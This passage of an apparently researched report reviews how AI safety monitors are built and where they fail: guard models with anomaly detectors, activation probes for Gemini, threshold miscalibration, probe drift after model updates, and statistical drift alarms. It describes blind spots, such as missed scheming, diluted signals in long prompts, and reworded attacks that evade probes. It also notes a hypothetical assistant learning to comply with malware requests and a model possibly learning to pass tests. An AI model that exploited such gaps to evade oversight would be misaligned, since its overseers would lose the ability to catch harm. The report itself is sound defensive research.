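| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
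| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The headline rise from 39% to 45% is from the last row, which includes the familiar harmful conversations. On the seven unforeseen failures alone, recall rises from 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both detectors.

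Almost all of the gain comes from four failures that the guard model already caught more than a third of the time. Detection rates for the other three stay close to zero. In the training data, function calls always succeed and are labeled "safe", and Feng and colleagues think the guard model learned that all function calls are safe. An anomaly detector is supposed to cover this kind of gap, but here it mostly failed. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can represent different situations in the same way if it didn't need to distinguish them in training, so a new failure may produce activations much like those of a familiar conversation.

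The other two detectors did worse than the guard model alone. The ensemble averaged 37.1%, because its five members gave very similar scores. The instruction-tuned model averaged 18.2% when it rated conversations against the principles, and the same method caught nothing with five of the six pretrained models. It sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme to keep false alarms at 1%. This fits with the finding in *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?* (Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan, 2025) that language models are markedly worse at spotting anomalies without labelled examples.

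Feng and colleagues also report that adding anomaly detectors to a small guard model can help more than using a much larger guard model. With both detectors, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7%, against 36.0% for a guard model with 32 billion parameters, about 20 times as many. This did not hold for Gemma 2, where the 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors reached 34.8%, against 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter guard model. The gain from adding detectors is also smaller at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the guard model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 33.7% alone, and the combinations with perplexity or Mahalanobis distance averaged between 34.9% and 36.0%.

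Training a guard model on more varied failures can help it catch some unforeseen ones, but a developer cannot know in advance which ones. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven held-out failures and measured recall on the remaining one. Some of the failures resemble each other, so an improvement could come from training on one similar failure rather than from variety. They therefore compared each guard model with a group of six, each trained on just one of the other failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single model with varied training caught 82% of scheming, against 58% for the group, but only 61% of jailbreaks, against the group's 69%. On insecure code, the single model caught only 2%.

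### False alarms on harmless Swahili

The guard model flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate on them to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

Suppose the company with a million conversations a day adds a Mahalanobis detector to its guard model, and 1% of its traffic then starts to arrive in Swahili. The detector flags about 9,840 of the 10,000 Swahili conversations and 9,900 of the others. Reviewers can read only 12,000 of these 19,740 alerts, so about four in ten go unread, including alerts about real harm in English. The operator would at least notice this failure immediately.

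The detector's high false positive rate on Swahili was also easy to fix. It fell to 7.6% when Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, and average recall on the harmful sets stayed at 44.8%. At the company, the total would then fall to about 10,660 alerts a day, which the reviewers can handle.

### When anomaly detection can be learned

A better detector might close the gap that MOOD exposes, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method is guaranteed to do better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. For example, a detector with a 1% false positive rate lets 99% of familiar inputs through, and if the unfamiliar inputs all look like that 99%, it catches none of them.

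*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when an algorithm that sees only familiar data can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, given enough data. It proves that this is impossible if the unfamiliar distribution can be anything, including one that overlaps the familiar distribution. For example, suppose a tenth of familiar messages are about chemistry. If unfamiliar messages are never about chemistry, the best detector lets every chemistry message through. If they are always about chemistry and are common enough, the best detector flags every chemistry message. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so however much of it the algorithm sees, it produces the same detector in both and must be wrong in at least one.

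Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection cannot be learned even though the two distributions do not overlap, though only for detectors of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removed that restriction. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only unfamiliar input is a single number that never occurs among them. Even after a million familiar samples, it could be any of the remaining numbers, so a detector that accepts nearly all new familiar numbers will almost certainly accept the unfamiliar one too. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. When α is 10%, this limit is 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error of 10%.

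Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions that make learning possible.

- Every unfamiliar input lies at least a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector can accept anything within τ of a training sample and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as samples accumulate.
- The distributions do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes no faster than a known rate. The detector can then either accept small neighbourhoods of the samples or accept regions where familiar data are dense.
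- The familiar inputs fill a convex region, one with no dents or holes, and have a density, so that they do not pile up on its edge. The detector accepts everything in the smallest convex shape around its samples.

These assumptions guarantee that a detector will eventually be good, but not that we can know in advance how much data it will need. A known limit on the size of the familiar region is enough to determine the number of samples beforehand under the first two assumptions, but not under the third.

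Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on standard tests because real data often have such helpful properties. A developer cannot count on those properties for an unforeseen failure, since knowing τ means knowing how different the failure will be. Some of MOOD's failures are very close to harmless text. For example, the model's reply about the playlist would have been correct, word for word, if the function had worked.

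### Unfamiliar, distant and uncertain

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors do not measure how unfamiliar an input is. Some measure whether the input produces unusual features inside a classifier, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Both can give the wrong answer about whether the input comes from a new distribution.

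Detectors that measure an input's distance from familiar data depend on the classifier's features. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where 50% is chance. This probability, called AUROC, is a standard score for detectors. Even when some features do capture the difference, thousands of irrelevant ones can obscure it. Keeping only the useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but these differed for each kind of unfamiliar image, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect in order to choose them.

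A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A photograph of several familiar objects can leave a classifier unsure which one to name, and the classifier can confidently mislabel an object it has never seen. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 models. On two language tasks, they accepted more than 90% of unfamiliar inputs.

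Li and colleagues review the usual remedies and find that none solves the problem. Ensembles measure uncertainty about the correct label, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain possible. An extra "none of the above" class works only if its training examples resemble the inputs that turn up later. Performance improves slowly as models get larger. Combining distance and uncertainty helps on some data but not others, similar to the uneven gains in MOOD.

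A model that estimates how probable an input is, as perplexity does, has a different problem. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and the model estimates only the denominator. A rare but legitimate question may have a low probability under both distributions. A standard lie may be quite probable under the familiar one.

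Distance can even rank harmful text as more normal than harmless text. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, took nine features from the internal states of a small language model and compared hateful with ordinary tweets of similar length. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 with these features. A Mahalanobis detector using the same features scored 0.444, worse than chance. The hateful tweets were centred further from the reference mean, but they were also more tightly clustered, and the average squared distance depends on both:

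average d² = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread within the group

If ordinary messages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, their average squared distance from 0 is 2. A harmful group with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.6 has an average squared distance of only 1.24, so it looks more normal than the ordinary messages. This reversal does not happen with every kind of text, since the same distance measure detected spam with an AUROC of 0.74.

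Choosing the detector to suit the model may recover some of the loss. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detector for an image classifier depends on the geometry of the classifier's features and the severity of the shift. They could use that geometry to shortlist good detectors without unfamiliar data. In MOOD, Mahalanobis distance worked better on the guard model's activations than on those of the original pretrained model, where average recall was only 39.4%. Attempts to find anomalies in the internal features of language models trained to misbehave in specific ways have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports good detection on some tasks but not all. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, concluded from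 similar tests that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that the detectors would not reliably catch.

The critique by Li and colleagues is strongest against anyone who treats an anomaly score as a measure of safety. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should be judged by how many wrong predictions it stops, not by how well it recognises new data. MOOD largely does this by counting the harmful conversations caught. By that measure the detectors help somewhat, even if it is unclear what they are detecting.

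### Whether a modest gain is worth the cost

Feng and colleagues accept that anomaly detectors will flag harmless conversations, but say developers can review these and add them to the training data. They also say the extra false alarms may be worth it if the monitor catches catastrophic failures.

Suppose the company's ten harmful conversations a day are all of kinds nobody foresaw, in the same mix as MOOD's seven sets. Adding Mahalanobis distance would raise the number flagged from 3.1 to 3.8 a day, or about five more a week. That increase would be very worthwhile if the harm is help with a weapon, but hardly worthwhile if it is a rude joke.

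The company could get a similar gain by lowering the guard model's threshold. At a false positive rate of 2%, the guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1% in MOOD, almost the same as with Mahalanobis distance at 1%. The lower threshold would add about 10,000 alerts a day. The detector would add fewer as long as harmless text as unusual by its measure as Swahili makes up less than about 1% of traffic. A company with a stable group of customers might stay below that level, but one expanding into new countries probably would not.

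Adding harmless text to what the detector treats as normal works well for a new language, since 20 examples can represent thousands of later conversations. It would work less well if every anomaly were different. Also, once the detector treats Swahili as normal, it may no longer flag a harmful conversation in Swahili, and the guard model would have to catch it alone. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it does not measure how often the guard model would succeed. A developer who teaches the detector that a language is normal should therefore also give the guard model examples of harm in that language.

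## Google's activation probes and other monitors with a fixed alarm threshold

A guard model has to process every conversation, and if it is as capable as the model it protects, it can double the cost of running the service. An activation probe is far cheaper because it reuses computation the protected model has already done. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, tests probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The best probes were nearly as accurate overall as a full language model, but simpler designs that worked on short prompts missed nearly every attack in long ones.

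### How a probe works

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. To train a probe, engineers run prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, save the activations from a layer near the middle, and fit a small classifier to them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages it over the n tokens of the prompt:

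score = b + (1/n) · Σ w · x(j), summed over j = 1 to n

Here x(j) is the list of activations at token j. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. The engineers then choose the alarm threshold using separate data.

The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds only a little arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need for the same job.

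### From short prompts to long ones

The 3,175 training examples consisted of 3,134 short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The tests included much longer prompts, in which a request came with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging dilutes the signal in such prompts, as it does with perplexity. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 4.5, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is about −1, the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe, which learns to give more weight to relevant tokens, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

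Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens sets off the alarm 0.01% of the time. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time.

For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise probe that computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A harmful passage therefore keeps its high score however long the prompt is, and a single odd token has less influence. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 designs. It found similar designs that also use the highest score.

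| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
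| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

Redesigning the attention probe fixed its failure on long prompts, and so did training it on long prompts. The second fix worked slightly better, but it made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, got most of the benefit.

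Neither remedy helped as much with multi-turn conversations, where an attack may become clear only after several harmless-looking messages. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks. The one probe in the table that caught nearly all of them also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help.

### Pairing a probe with a larger model

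A language model can check the cases where a probe's score is inconclusive. In the system Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and leaves the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared systems by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A probe paired with Flash could achieve a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The lowest error came from referring about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the error bars are wide.

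How well the pair works after a shift depends on where the new scores fall. If harmless prompts drift into the middle band, Flash processes more prompts and the operator's costs rise, but accuracy may not fall. If a new kind of attack scores as low as ordinary traffic, as long attacks did with the linear probe, the probe never passes it to Flash.

The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had deliberately reworded, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

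### Good ranking, bad threshold

A monitor can tell harmful from harmless cases quite well and still fail because its threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC, also called ROC-AUC, does not show this failure, because it measures only how often a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

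Suppose four harmless messages score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three harmful ones score 7, 8 and 9. A monitor that flags any score of 5 or more makes no mistakes, and its AUROC is 100%. If every score then rises by 2, the AUROC is still 100%, but the monitor flags two of the four harmless messages.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, looked for such failures in four detectors that read a model's internal states, including a linear probe. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated instruction dataset, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on which of four language models it was reading.

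With so few calibration prompts, chance could explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but not these figures. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on an equally small sample of real-user prompts, it raised fewer false alarms, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples, some of which came from the same curated collection as the original calibration prompts. Those prompts therefore scored as unusually harmless, which set the threshold too low.

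Calibrating on real-user prompts brought MTK's false positive rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average recall over 12 families of published attacks also fell, because much of the earlier recall had come from a threshold that real users would have triggered constantly. Recall dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

The detectors missed nearly all attacks in some families. With Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 91.8% on one family but caught only 0.2% of its attacks. This can happen if nearly all the attacks score higher than about 92% of harmless prompts but below the threshold, which only the top 5% of harmless prompts exceed. With Llama-2, recall on the same family jumped from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small calibration error can therefore determine whether the detector catches nearly all of these attacks or very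 few. At a stricter false positive target of 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, even though average AUROC reached 96.2%.

With Llama-3, adding examples of the missed family to MTK's reference bank raised recall on that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average recall on the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same kind of change lowered recall on the target family from 44% to 32% and on the others from 47% to under 10%. A developer who patches one gap this way has to retest all the other families.

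A threshold can also look perfect in calibration. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a guardrail for email assistants that flags a reply if its wording is too close to the stored emails the assistant has consulted. The guardrail is meant to stop malicious instructions that copy themselves from one message to the next. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two language models, using 192 harmless replies from each, and none of these replies triggered an alert. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction implies that at most about 2% of new replies from the same source should have triggered one.

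Xiao then changed the wording of the requests and the format of the stored emails. The guardrail flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies (7.8%) from GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from GPT-6.1 Sol. At the calibrated threshold, it also caught only 1 of the 19 Luna replies that passed a planted test instruction on to later agents, compared with 11 at its default threshold.

Half of the harmless tasks asked the assistant to quote an email or reuse a template, which is probably more copying than ordinary correspondence involves. Sol completed nearly all of these tasks and Luna less than a third, so Sol may have set off more alarms because it more often did what was asked. The guardrail's poor ability to tell harmful replies from harmless ones is a bigger weakness than its calibration. Its AUROC on Luna's replies, 19 of which were harmful, was only 64%, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

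### When the protected model changes

A probe is trained on one version of a model, and companies keep releasing new versions. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated such updates with artificial noise. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, lists of about a thousand numbers that represent a text inside a language model. They then added noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifier. Noise that they describe as about one degree of rotation cut the classifier's AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

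The classifier's mean confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answers, fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Of its wrong answers, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. This happens because noise can push a score far past the boundary onto the wrong side, where confidence is high again. An operator who tracks average confidence would see a modest drop, and would need correct labels to discover that the answers had become useless.

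The version with random noise disturbs embeddings by much more than "one degree". Sahoo and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1. The total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns the embedding by roughly 31 degrees. Another version moves every embedding by 0.02, or about one degree, in the same direction. But a uniform move changes all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly affect their ranking, which is what AUROC measures. Sahoo and colleagues report that larger moves of this kind also reduced AUROC to about chance, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. They caution that real updates may cause different kinds of drift.

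Real updates do less damage to the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models and changed the models in twelve ordinary ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 5 points or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of tests, though the median loss was only 4 to 6 points. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

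Fine-tuning usually preserves the information a probe needs but changes how the activations encode it. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair keeps the old probe and needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, then fits a formula that converts the new activations to match the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 70%.

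A good AUROC after a model update does not show that the old threshold still works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 updates of public models, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 tests. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a base Mistral model was replaced with the version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell by less than 0.6 percentage points in that test, and no other test had a larger change. None of the 18 tests would have met Duan's criteria for a failing probe.

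The probe's recall in the Mistral test doubled, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because the threshold was too low and the probe flagged more inputs, both harmful and harmless. At the company whose reviewers can read 12,000 alerts a day, alerts would rise to about 151,000 a day. The reviewers could read only a small share of them, and would find 0.6 harmful conversations a day instead of 4.

Another Mistral update had the opposite effect. False positives almost disappeared and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC dropped by only 0.4 points. The operator would see far fewer alerts and might mistake that for an improvement.

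Shire and Kim recommend that after each update, the operator run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and set a new threshold from their scores. In the nine tests where they tried this, the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target without new labels. This method needs prompts that resemble current traffic and that no attacker can alter. It also restores only the false positive rate. In the worst Mistral test, recall ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. Converting the activations, as Duan did, controlled the false positive rate less reliably. With one common way of fitting the conversion, the rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine tests.

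### Models that learn while in use

Checking a probe after each update is practical when a company releases a new version every few months. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its weights as it talks to users. Evaluators test one set of weights, but a month later users are dealing with another, which the essay argues is no longer the model they evaluated.

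Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some security professionals object to such refusals because they have a legitimate need. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually learn that an objection is a good reason to comply. The evaluators' report on its refusals would then be out of date, even though nobody had attacked the assistant. The same weights hold both its skills and its safety training, so learning one thing can overwrite another. A model that only looks up notes from earlier conversations is easier to correct, since the operator can delete a harmful note.

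In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests re-evaluating a model whenever it drifts beyond a set limit from its evaluated state, logging what it has learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that stay fixed. It concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed. Constant re-evaluation might also teach the model how to pass the tests. The Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not arrived for the most advanced models and was still some way off.

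If a regulator or developer set a limit on drift using the general similarity between two models' activations, the limit could allow changes that disable a monitor. When Shire and Kim compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, a standard measure of this similarity was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer they examined, but the probe's false positive rate more than tripled. The developer would therefore also need to keep measuring the monitor's own error rates, using harmless prompts for false alarms and labelled harmful ones for recall.

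## Alarms that report when a safety classifier's inputs have changed

Operators rarely have correct labels for current traffic in time to notice that a classifier has started to fail, and the classifier's confidence can stay fairly high when this happens, as in the test by Sahoo and colleagues. A common remedy is a second monitor that raises an alarm when the classifier's scores no longer resemble those from calibration. These alarms quickly detect large, sudden changes but are much worse at detecting small ones, and they do not measure whether the classifier has become less accurate.

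### Three ways to detect a change

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares a window of recent scores with a frozen reference, a set of scores saved while the classifier was working well. For every possible score s, it compares the share of scores at or below s in the two sets, and takes the largest gap:

D = max over s of |share of recent scores ≤ s − share of reference scores ≤ s|

Suppose the reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and the latest ten are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Eight of the ten reference scores are at most 5, but only three of the latest ten are, so the proportions differ by 0.5. No other score gives a larger difference, so this is D. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. D can reveal that scores have risen, fallen or spread out, but apart from the reference scores, it is not affected by any scores older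 than the window.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. After each observation x, it computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln(g(x) / f(x)))

where f(x) is the probability of x in the old regime and g(x) its probability in the new one. Suppose 10% of scores were high before the change and 30% are high after it. Each high score adds ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 to the total, and each low score subtracts about 0.25. In the old regime the total keeps falling back to 0. In the new one it rises by about 0.15 per score, so it reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after roughly 33 scores.

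The operator has to guess g because nobody knows in advance what the new regime will look like. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) measures how much longer the alarm takes when less is known about g. The detector monitors the errors of software that predicts where nearby road users will go. Guo and Su altered recorded trajectories from a known moment onwards, so that the predictions got worse, and counted the time steps until the alarm. The average delay was 8.2 steps when the detector was given the exact distribution of the new errors, 9.1 when it was given only their mean and variance, and 12.4 when it was given only the assumption that errors would rise by at least a fixed amount. The false alarm rate stayed near 0.035 in all three cases, which Guo and Su attribute to its dependence on f rather than g.

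But f can be hard to specify too. Normal driving had a low-error mode and a high-error mode, which made up between 6% and 42% of the data, depending on the roads and the prediction software. A single threshold is too sensitive for one mode or too slow for the other, so Guo and Su estimate the current mode at each step and adjust the threshold. In simulations where each mode tended to persist for a while, this cut the delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2 at the same false alarm level.

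A betting test treats the question as a game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each score arrives, bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In one version, a score x multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(x − μ)

where μ is the average score in the old regime and λ is the size of the bet. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 2, a score of 0.1 leaves the wealth unchanged, a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.8, and a score of 0.6 doubles it. Gains and losses cancel on average while the old regime lasts, but the wealth tends to grow if scores rise.

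Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the bettor rich. If the wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no expected growth in the old regime, then

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An operator who raises the alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. If the bettor stops on reaching 20, the expected final wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20.

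Repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm above the test's stated rate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run 20 times on independent data, has a 64% chance of giving at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a standard test repeated after every new observation gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

The guarantee holds only if the bettor chooses λ before seeing the score and the value of μ is correct. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a draft of the monitoring software that used the current score to choose λ. In a simulated fair game of 500 steps, the draft raised a false alarm 40% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the corrected version. In other simulations, false alarm rates were at most 0.8% when the software had the true value of μ and up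 to 4.5% when it estimated μ from 500 scores. Given unlimited time, a bettor who adapts would profit from any error in μ, even if the traffic never changed.

### Four classifiers and five kinds of shift

Leong tested a Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two built on large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), long texts containing a harmful passage, jailbreaks from public databases, and harmful prompts with a machine-optimised suffix.

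The first 100 or 200 scores in the stream served as the reference, and the window had the same length. Leong set the threshold so that only about 3% of 50 streams without a shift exceeded it. Leong ran each combination of classifier, shift and window length with 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm went off after the shift began and stayed silent on a paired stream without a shift.

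By this standard, the alarm succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The alarm eventually went off in all 800 runs, so the 106 failures were all false alarms. It went off before the shift in 68 runs and on the paired stream in 45, with 7 runs counted in both groups.

The false alarm rate on the paired streams of 500 prompts each ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. Even a 2% rate would be too high for the company with a million conversations a day, because its daily traffic contains 2,000 stretches of 500 conversations and would produce about 40 false alarms. The company would have to calibrate on much longer streams, which would raise the threshold and slow detection.

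The table gives the average delay in prompts over both window lengths.

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The alarm detected suffixes quickly and paraphrases slowly with the two large classifiers, and did the opposite with DeBERTa. An operator who tunes the alarm on one classifier therefore can't assume the same settings will work on another.

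The test conditions were favourable, because the traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step. It's also unclear what the alarm was responding to. The test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long texts, yet the alarm still went off after 25 to 47 prompts on average. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a fall in accuracy.

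### Small changes and mixed traffic

Most shifts affect only part of the traffic. If a share m of conversations comes from a new regime, the gap between the old and new score distributions is at most m. Leong's threshold for DeBERTa was about 0.19 even with a reference of 500 scores, so the new regime would have to make up nearly a fifth of traffic before the alarm became reliable. In a simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm similarly needed 20% new traffic to detect the shift at least 80% of the time. CUSUM needed only 4%, because it adds up weak evidence, but at that level it took about 930 prompts to detect the shift.

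Even 4% is far above the level of misuse at the company, where 10 conversations in a million are harmful. Misuse could increase a thousandfold and still make up only 1% of traffic.

Harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. Leong calibrated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on one collection of harmless prompts and then ran it on 3,768 prompts from several sources, including creative writing, computer code and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. DeBERTa had wrongly scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed these, but the scores of the rest still looked unusual. Recalibrating on a representative mix brought the rate down to 2.6%. CUSUM gave contradictory results, with almost constant false alarms in one run and hardly any difference from the mixed traffic in another.

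The alarm depends on its reference distribution, just as the classifier depends on its training data. Its performance also depends on the number of reference scores. An earlier version of Leong's paper reported that the betting test detected weak shifts better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm, but the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm only 100. Leong withdrew the claim. When both had 500 and the new regime made up 30% of traffic, both detected the shift in all ten streams, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm was faster, detecting it after 72 prompts rather than 123.

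For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference that the operator keeps updating with recent traffic. This should reduce false alarms from slow, harmless change, but a harmful change that is slow enough would also become part of the reference.

### Why reweighting failed without warning

After an alarm, the operator does not know the classifier's error rates. Leong tried to restore the classifier's guarantee with weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to old calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple linear classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. For three of the four safety classifiers, every case received the same weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect.

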